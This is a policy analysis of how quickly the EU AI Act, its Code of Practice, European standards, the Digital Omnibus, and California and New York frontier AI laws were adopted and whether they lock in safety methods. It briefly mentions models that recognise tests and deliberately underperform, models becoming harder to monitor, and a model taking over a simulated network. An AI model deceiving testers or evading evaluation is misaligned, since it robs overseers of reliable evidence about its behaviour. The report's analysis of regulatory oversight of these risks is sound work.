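| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | – | – | – |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 | Yearly reviews due from January 2027 |
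| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | About 22 | Changes agreed before it applied |

The Code of Practice and the standard are voluntary. For the Code, "applies from" means the date the legal duties it covers began. For the standard, it means the date when following it first gave companies a legal benefit.

### The AI Act

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, took more than three years to agree on the AI Act. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the European Commission proposed it. Its duties start in stages, and the Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists seven start dates between February 2025 and August 2028.

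The 51 months in the table describe the law as a whole and probably overstate how long the rules for general-purpose models took. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on these models. The Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, and the Council first agreed a position that dealt with general-purpose AI in December 2022. Measured from then, the adoption lag was 32 months, which is a better guide to how long Europe took to regulate frontier models once legislators had decided to do so.

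Enforcement took another year, as the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, when it and national authorities began enforcing the Act, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). Less than four months later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, how the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission had also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

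The Commission could ask about problems from 2026 under duties that legislators had settled two years earlier. A long adoption lag therefore does not necessarily limit a regulator to old problems, but it left the Commission without these enforcement powers for the first two years after the Act entered into force.

### The Code of Practice

The EU moved much faster on the Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, started the drafting process at the end of September 2024. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, the drafters published versions in November, December and March, then released the final text on 10 July 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May by about ten weeks but finished 23 days before the developers'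 duties under the Act began.

The drafters could also make large changes between versions without a vote in the Parliament. From March to July 2025, they merged the safety chapter's 16 commitments into ten. They also stopped requiring developers to meet a security standard from RAND, a research organisation, and made it an optional reference.

However, the drafters could work this fast only because they were filling in the details of an existing law. They did not have to settle whether to regulate or who the law would cover. A government without such a law would also need time to pass one.

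The EU GPAI Code of Practice provides for a review at least every two years, so the first is due by summer 2027. The Commission does not appear to have revised the Code early. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the same three measures on responsibility for risk that the July 2025 text contained. If the text is still unchanged in December 2026, it has lasted almost 17 months.

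The AI Office can influence how companies apply the Code without rewriting it. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, it discussed clauses that let a developer advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. OpenAI's framework has such a clause. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The Commission's October report also gives a detailed checklist for assigning responsibility within a company. Counting only new versions of the Code would miss this guidance.

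### Why the European standards ran late

Europe has been slowest at writing technical standards. These standards are meant to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They are the best evidence so far of how long it takes to write formal technical standards for AI, although they are not aimed at frontier models.

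The process starts when the Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts a text and opens it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. National members then normally hold a formal vote. Finally, the Commission checks the standard against the law and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, if a company follows the standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

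The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on 22 May 2023. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

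The following month, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the standards committee, gave the deadline as August 2026, apparently without taking the new one into account. The slides projected that the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, which proved right for one of them.

That standard, EN 18286, describes a quality management system, which is the set of procedures an organisation uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. The working group agreed on a draft on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to the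 same database. The Parliament's timeline also gives October, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation. The working group spent 29 of those months agreeing on a draft, and the enquiry, approval and the Commission's check took the other 12. As with many US federal rules, most of the time passed before the public could comment on a formal proposal.

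The drafting took so long partly because the committee began before the law was finished. The Commission sent its first request 14 months before the EU published the AI Act, so the committee had to write technical details for legal duties that legislators could still change. The Commission then had to send a second request to bring the requirements into line with the final text.

The committee couldn't simply adopt existing international standards either. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

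The committee's size made agreement harder. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods, participation and governance. By November 2025, the risk management group was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft.

Despite those numbers, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a European trade union body helps to produce. Many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard before, according to the committee's slides, which could explain how both complaints are true. The committee may have had plenty of members but too few who understood the technology, the law and the drafting process.

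Commission reviews also sent drafts back for more work. In 2025, officials found that the cybersecurity draft did not meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. This took time, but a standard that the Commission refused to cite would have given companies no legal protection.

These explanations involve both procedure and the difficulty of the work, as do those in the American dispute over ossification. A smaller committee might have finished sooner, but it would still have had to work out what accuracy or human oversight means for very different kinds of AI. Nobody has measured how much of the 29 months each cause accounts for.

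### What the 2025 shortcut changed

In autumn 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the AI standards the Commission had requested. On 30 September, they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to that request until the committee had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. Two weeks later, they adopted a package that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional and temporary.

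Under the package, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, which the full working groups would then see for final comments. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a draft without the usual formal vote if it received a positive vote in the public enquiry. They aimed to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026.

The first part addressed the stage that had taken the longest. The second could save only part of the 12 months that followed drafting, and it has a drawback. When CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard, so a company could be following a first version with known objections still unanswered. CEN and CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication, but they did not say when it would be ready.

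Several members of the technical committee doing the drafting also warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to CMS, a law firm. ETUC reported that the committee's chair drew up a plan to take such concerns into account. CEN and CENELEC pointed out that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

In summer 2025, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that AI standards are developed openly and inclusively. She has since asked the Commission for more transparency, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 27 November 2026).

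The shortcut has so far produced less than its designers hoped. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the standards on risk management, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and human oversight as drafts in July. The committee's guide to the forthcoming standards, meant to help companies cope with the delay, was also unfinished. By October, the Commission had cited only one of the standards, EN 18286. EN 18286 is poor evidence that the drafting group helped, because the standard's own working group had agreed on the text before the package took effect.

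The high-risk duties that EN 18286 supports will first apply in December 2027, nearly 26 months after the working group agreed on the draft. If the wording changed little after that, companies will start with a text more than two years old, unless the committee has finished a second version by then. The delay matters less for a standard on quality management than it would for one that set out how to test a model.

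The standards process for frontier models has not begun. According to the Parliament's timeline, as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the Code of Practice instead. If it sent a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first citation would come in mid-2030. Experts could move faster the second time because the law is settled and they have more practice, but they may find it harder to agree on how to test frontier models than on quality management.

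### The Digital Omnibus

Because the standards were late, companies had little technical guidance on how to comply with the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission had also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that this was the second missed deadline and that several countries had yet to name their enforcement bodies.

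On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to amend the AI Act. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the deadline it was meant to move. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. The amendment entered into force just under two years after the Act did.

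The Omnibus mainly postponed duties, by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and by 12 months for those built into regulated products. The preamble to its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

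The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than a set date. The Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

With fixed dates, companies know when they must be ready, but the standards may still be late. EN 18286 took 12 months to go from an agreed draft to a citation. At that pace, the committee would have to agree on drafts of the remaining standards by early December 2026 for the Commission to cite them before the stand-alone rules apply. If more of the drafts miss that date, the EU may again have to choose between enforcing the rules without the standards and postponing the rules.

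The Omnibus therefore shows that the EU can change a major AI law in about eight months, but it is weak evidence that the EU can update the technical content of its rules that quickly. Moving a date requires no agreement on how to test or safeguard a model. Legislators also had to act before a deadline that nearly everyone involved knew companies would struggle to meet. An amendment that imposed new technical duties on powerful companies would probably face more opposition and could take much longer.

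The Omnibus also softened a duty to train staff in AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component and gave the AI Office stronger powers to investigate companies. It left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission must now request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product-safety laws together. That should make compliance simpler, but it gives the standards bodies more work.

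The clearest update to the Act's content was a pair of new bans, one on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans apply if a provider intends its system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The Commission had not proposed the bans. The Council and the Parliament added them in their negotiating positions in March 2026, and the bans apply from 2 December, about nine months later.

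The preamble justifies the bans by citing technological and social developments since the EU adopted the Act, including the widespread use of AI to create such material. Legislators responded to new technology in well under a year in this case. But they were banning a use of AI that few people would defend, which is easier to agree on than a better way to evaluate frontier models.

### California and New York

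American states have passed frontier AI laws faster than the EU, though one attempt failed. California's legislature passed SB 1047 within seven months of its introduction in February 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then asked a group of experts to advise on AI policy, and they published their final report in June 2025.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced its successor, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it applied from 1 January 2026. Its adoption lag was slightly less than 12 months, about a quarter of the lag for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

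California's timeline also depends on the starting point. When Wiener introduced SB 53, it mainly protected whistleblowers and supported a public computing project. He added the duty for large developers to publish safety frameworks in July 2025, less than six months before it applied. But much of the debate about that duty had already happened over SB 1047. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months to bring a frontier safety law into effect.

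The longest of these figures is the best guide to how quickly a legislature can respond to a new problem. The shortest measures how quickly it can act after the issue has been debated. A study of only the bills that became law would leave out SB 1047 and the months California spent on it.

Legislators introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments also moved its start date to 1 January 2027, about 22 months after the bill was introduced. As with the EU's high-risk rules, legislators changed the law before companies had to comply with it, so they could not have based the changes on how the rules worked in practice.

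California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating. These reviews could help keep the law's coverage current, but the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them.

### Presidential orders and federal bills

A US president can act faster than a legislature. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The department had to use emergency-style powers from the Defense Production Act of 1950 because Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI.

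In September 2024, the department proposed a rule to formalize regular reporting, under the usual notice-and-comment procedure. It had not issued a final version by 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The order had lasted 448 days, or less than 15 months.

Of these rules, Biden's executive order on AI was the quickest to impose duties on frontier developers and the easiest to remove. Trump revoked it in a day, ending its reporting requirement without replacing it with a better method of oversight.

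Congress has been much slower. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI systems. By October 2026, Congress had not passed a general safety law for frontier models. In a survival table, these federal efforts would be censored, meaning that their total duration is not yet known.

Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If such efforts succeed, the California and New York laws could stop applying to companies long before the states revise them.

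Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more willing to act. Uuk describes a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. A president who opposes a bill could still veto it, as Governor Newsom did with California's SB 1047.

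## What AI rules actually fix in place

A law can lock in a safety method only if its text names one or discourages developers from using a better one, no matter how long the law took to pass. The main safety duties for developers of frontier models come from the AI Act, the Code of Practice that fills in its details, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Some of these duties name a method, some set a result, and some require a process, such as assessing and reporting a risk. Others require developers to match the "state of the art" without listing what that includes.

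### What developers have to do

The EU AI Act's Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing (red-teaming). This is the only safety method Article 55 names, and it covers many techniques, so a developer could have met the requirement with human attackers in 2024 and automated ones in 2026.

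The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these models, expands the four duties into ten commitments with 32 measures. Half of the measures concern reports, responsibilities within the company, incidents and record-keeping.

SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing their approach to ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. It does not specify which tests or safeguards the framework should contain.

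| Main demand | AI Act, Article 55 (4 duties) | Code, safety chapter (32 measures) | SB 53 (10 framework topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a named method | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reach a result | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Follow a process | 2 | 24 | 10 |
| Match the state of the art | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The table lists each duty once, by its main requirement, so Article 55's evaluation duty appears under the state of the art even though it also names adversarial testing. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the Code lets a developer release a model only if its risks are acceptable, which the table lists as a result. But developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so another reader might call this a process.

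New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely resembles SB 53. Developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it left developers to choose their own training techniques and tests.

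None of the four texts requires a particular alignment technique. The Code calls for safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives eight examples, including filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and releasing a model in stages. The last example is "other emerging safety mitigations". Anthropic could therefore redesign its classifiers without a change to the Code.

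One example in the Code is training a model to refuse certain requests or give unhelpful answers. This began to look dated less than a month after the Commission published the Code, when OpenAI introduced safe-completion training. OpenAI's duties stayed the same because the Code offers refusal training only as an example.

The reporting duties are a little less flexible. Before release, a developer must send the AI Office a Model Report that lists the topics on which it intends the model to refuse instructions. This list fits a model that screens requests by topic better than it fits one trained to check its own answers. But even when the fit is poor, the developer can complete the list with very little effort and without changing how it trains the model.

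### The security controls the Code names

Security is the exception, because an appendix to the Code lists 25 objectives for protecting models and the systems that hold them, and pairs each with specific controls. For example, developers should keep intruders off the network by using multi-factor authentication and 802.1x, a protocol that checks a device before letting it connect. Stored model weights need encryption with at least 256-bit security, and the keys should be kept on a dedicated security chip.

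The Code names these methods specifically, but it treats meeting the objective as the real duty. A developer may replace any of the listed controls with another that achieves the same objective, as long as it justifies the choice in its Model Report. Many of the controls, such as software updates and email filtering, are ordinary computer security measures, which probably go out of date more slowly than safeguards designed for AI.

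A definition in the same chapter may become outdated sooner. Developers must set a security goal that covers, among others, outside attackers who do not work for a state, which the Code defines as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network so cheaply that €1 million may now pay for a far stronger attack than ten people could mount. A developer that planned only for the ten people would be underprepared. The Code reduces this risk by requiring the security goal to take account of what current and expected models can do.

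### The 10^25 threshold

The clearest fixed technical number in the EU's rules is the training compute threshold that determines which models they cover. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26, and California adds the revenue test for its main duties.

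Training computation was a reasonable stand-in for capability when developers improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of training text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^11 per token for this model, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10^16, a hundred times as many, and may solve much harder problems.

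The Act counts toward its threshold any computation that improves a model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the creation of synthetic training data. It does not count computation the model later uses to answer questions. The extra training that teaches a model to reason does count, but it may be too small to push the total over the threshold.

Besides reasoning at run time, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists greater efficiency, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Each can make a model more capable without more training computation.

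The threshold can also cover too many models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to five to 15 companies. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would exempt those models, but it would also exempt more small, capable reasoning models, so no single value can correct both errors.

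The Act also provides ways to correct how the threshold classifies individual models. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. When deciding whether to do so, it can consider the number of users, how easily the model can be used at scale and what tools the model can operate, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

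Once the Act covers a model, the Code requires developers to consider how much computing power the model will have at run time, and to test it with enough to avoid underestimating what it can do. If more run-time computation materially increases the model's abilities, that is also a reason to update its Model Report.

### A quick power that the Commission has been slow to use

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which amends specified parts of a law without a new legislative process. The Commission drafts the change, consults experts from the member states and adopts it. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to block the act, though they cannot rewrite it. Either can extend this period by another three months.

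Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

So far, this power has not kept the threshold current. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

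The following February, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 kept the original threshold.

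A new threshold adopted by the Commission in autumn 2025 could have been in force by spring 2026, even with the longest objection period. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the procedure is too rigid. The Commission had a fairly quick procedure and a legal duty to use it when necessary, but it still had to decide what should replace 10^25. Governments that wanted relief for local companies and experts who wanted to cover the most dangerous models could agree that the threshold was outdated but disagree about its replacement.

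The Commission can use a delegated act to change the threshold, but not to rewrite the duties in Article 55. If adversarial testing stopped being useful, the Parliament and the Council would have to remove it from the law themselves. It is fairly unlikely to become obsolete because it is defined so broadly, whereas a named benchmark probably would have.

### How the texts make room for better methods

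Several provisions in the EU's rules limit the damage if part of the text goes out of date. Under Article 55, developers can follow the Code or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If they follow neither, they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A developer with a better method therefore need not wait for an amendment to use it.

Developers who sign the Code agree to carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and the same minimum applies to their methods for modelling and estimating risks. They must therefore update their methods when the state of the art advances, and they may use more advanced ones. Under the Code, an alternative that is more efficient and has equal or better safety results should also count as an advance in the state of the art.

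The Code's evaluation requirements address problems that have made particular tests stop being useful. Developers must show that their results are accurate and reproducible, and that they predict behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests keeping test questions out of training data as one way to show accuracy. Developers must also use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, and the Code's definition of deception includes recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. These requirements don't name a technique for detecting such behaviour, so researchers can keep improving their techniques without a change to the text.

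Developers must review their own documents more often than the Commission has to review the Code. They must assess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or a change in a model's abilities suggests the framework is no longer adequate. They generally have to update the Model Reports for their most capable models every six months. An important improvement in evaluation methods can require an earlier update if it undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable.

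Under this arrangement, the parts most likely to change go in documents that developers write, and the public text, which changes more slowly, sets out what those documents must cover. Anthropic did something similar when it moved its detailed plans out of its policy and into a separate roadmap. In the EU, however, developers must also send the documents to a regulator that can question them.

Between reviews, the European Commission can issue guidance. Its *General FAQ* says the Commission may also propose a streamlined process for updates. The drafting chairs wanted to allow emergency changes that took effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. A new version would not automatically bind existing signatories, since the Commission says it would invite them to sign again.

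Neither Article 55 nor the Code's safety chapter has a sunset clause of the kind Marchant and others recommend. The nearest equivalent is that developers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. Following a standard would give them a stronger legal benefit, the presumption of conformity. If the Commission eventually cites a standard that describes tests in detail, that standard could fix methods in place much more firmly than the Code does now. The present rules are flexible partly because nobody has written those standards.

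### Who decides what is state of the art

When a law doesn't specify methods, someone still has to choose them. Critics can fairly object that "state of the art" only leaves that choice to a regulator, an outside auditor or the companies themselves.

The Code defines best practice as whatever frontier developers accept as the best available methods at the time, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A company therefore cannot defend an evaluation simply by showing that all its competitors use it. Someone has to judge which research is both at the forefront and reliable enough to use.

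Developers make that judgement first. They must record why they chose a method, and the AI Office can ask to see the record. A cautious official might accept a familiar benchmark quickly but demand much more evidence for a new technique. Developers would then have a reason to stay with the familiar benchmark, which would be a form of technical lock-in even though the rule never mentions that benchmark.

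Researchers may also disagree about what works, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's differing results with stories about well-behaved AI suggest. A regulator who demanded the state-of-the-art alignment technique in 2026 would have had no agreed technique to name. The Code avoids the worst of this problem by requiring "appropriate" safety mitigations, though it adds that these will often mean the state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced.

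A rule that names a safety method and a rule that refers to the state of the art both depend on someone's choice of method. When the rule names the method, its drafters make that choice years earlier, when they know less about the models it will cover. Referring to the state of the art postpones the choice until someone can use current evidence. It also makes the rule less predictable, since a developer may learn only after the fact that the Commission considers its tests inadequate. *Recital 116*, part of the AI Act's explanatory text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, suggests consulting independent experts when drawing up codes, which might make such disagreements rarer.

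California's SB 53 leaves the choice of safety methods almost entirely to industry. A developer describes how it incorporates standards and industry best practices, but no agency has to approve its methods. This nearly eliminates the risk of a regulator insisting on an old test, but it also allows a developer to choose a weak test, disclose it and still comply with the law.

### When a voluntary code is hard to refuse

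A second objection is to calling the Code "voluntary". If refusing it leads to enough trouble, its measures become compulsory in practice, and the right to use other methods is of little use.

The Commission's FAQ says that developers who do not sign the Code will have to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. A small team might sign to avoid the extra correspondence.

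But this pressure is limited, because signatories can withdraw at any time and companies can decline to sign, as Meta publicly did in July 2025. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus also weakened one route to making a code compulsory by removing the Commission's power under the original EU AI Act to approve a code formally and give it general validity throughout the EU. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

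Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can set common rules by itself if the AI Office finds a code of practice inadequate. Those rules would bind every developer of the models they cover, including companies that had refused to sign the code.

The effect on safety methods depends on what the Code would make compulsory. A developer pushed into following a rule that says "use at least state-of-the-art evaluations" may find it expensive, but is not tied to the evaluations of July 2025. The objection that the Code fixes methods in place is much stronger for the 25 security controls. A company outside the Code might adopt them exactly as written because they are easier to explain to an official than an equally good alternative.

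### Enforcing duties that name no method

Flexible duties are also harder to check. An official can easily tell whether a company ran The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, but deciding whether the company's cyber evaluations were state of the art takes people who understand the models, the tests and the research.

The Commission may not have enough technical staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of staff in its evaluation unit at 36. The drafting chairs had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. They also thought the Commission needed higher pay and faster hiring to compete for technical experts, as the UK's AI Security Institute had done. They found that its existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines for anyone to follow frontier developments full-time, which matters a great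 deal for a rule that refers to the frontier.

Guidance also takes time. The European Commission published its report on how companies should allocate responsibility for risk more than 15 months after the Code. The report mainly explains a measure that is already among the most detailed in the chapter and that lists arrangements presumed to be sufficient. If that measure needed a legal analysis and a checklist, officials and developers will probably need at least as much help with "state-of-the-art" evaluation.

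Defenders of flexible rules can point to the Commission's enforcement powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself instead of relying on companies' paperwork, restrict access to the EU market, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It remains untested whether 36 people can use these powers effectively against several of the world's richest companies.

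The Code also combines its broad standards with specific provisions that are easy to verify. For each relevant evaluation, a developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer must normally involve qualified outside evaluators, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Code suggests at least 20 working days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. An official can check all of these without first deciding which benchmark is best, and they don't become outdated when the benchmark changes.

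That combination is better at catching a developer that did too little than one that carefully ran the wrong tests. Officials still need technical judgement to catch the second kind. More detailed rules would reduce that need at first, but it would return whenever someone revised the list of required tests.

### Paying for an old method or losing a better one

An outdated rule that keeps developers from using a better test or safeguard makes people less safe, which is worse than the wasted money and staff time when a rule makes them run an old test alongside newer ones. People who make the lock-in argument often treat the two as equally harmful. Most of the technical requirements in the Code set minimums, so at worst they could waste money and staff time.

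A rule that requires an obsolete test can reduce safety if the developer's budget is fixed. For example, a required benchmark might take up two of an evaluation team's 20 working days. If the company hired more people or delayed the release by two days, the rule would cost money but not reduce safety. If it kept the same team and release date, the team would have two fewer days for better tests. The Code partly guards against this by requiring enough time, staff and computing power for each evaluation.

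These texts rarely prohibit a method outright. One example is the Code's rule that developers may not train models on the inputs or outputs of independent outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. A developer that learned of a new jailbreak from such a test might have to ask before using the transcripts to fix it. But the rule prevents contamination of the test, and evaluators can lift the restriction when a repair is urgent.

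Article 55 requires "standardised" protocols, which could exclude new evaluations because they are rarely standardised when they first become useful. If officials read the word strictly, they could prefer an established test to a better one published last month. The Code currently supports a looser reading, because it also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which no fixed protocol can fully specify.

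SB 53 can bind a developer to a method it chose. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't. Anthropic once switched to better autonomy tests before amending the policy that named the old ones. Under SB 53, a similar departure from a published framework could break the law. Developers can amend their frameworks quickly, since they don't need the state's approval and have 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. But the law still gives them a reason to describe their methods vaguely, which makes their promises harder for outsiders to check.

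A rule can also reduce safety by accepting an old method as sufficient, even if it allows newer ones. If a future harmonised standard described a particular set of tests, a developer that ran them would benefit from a presumption of conformity even after models had learned to recognise the tests. The developer would then have less legal reason to pay for better ones. Requirements to match "at least" the state of the art are meant to prevent this, but they will work only if officials are willing to tell a company that a test it has passed no longer counts.

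## The size of the mismatch under different assumptions

A rule that names safety methods starts to fall behind while officials are still writing it. How far behind it is on its first day depends on the adoption lag, L, and the half-life of the methods, h. If drafters choose the best methods available when they start work, and developers replace methods at a constant rate, then

share of named methods still current = 2^(−L/h)

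The table's half-lives of 1.5 and six years are illustrative, but its adoption lags are based on real rules. Four years is about the average GAO found in 2009 for 16 federal rules, 1.1 years is the Cato Institute's median for major rules, and 0.8 years is roughly how long the EU took over its Code of Practice. The last column gives the average share over the following two years if nobody revises the rule.

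| Half-life (years) | Adoption lag (years) | Current on the first day | Average over the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 16% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 60% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 69% | 45% |
| 6 | 4 | 63% | 56% |
| 6 | 1.1 | 88% | 79% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 91% | 81% |

Only the ratio of L to h matters, so a rule about long-lived methods that takes four years to make is about as up to date when it starts as a rule about short-lived methods that takes 1.1 years.

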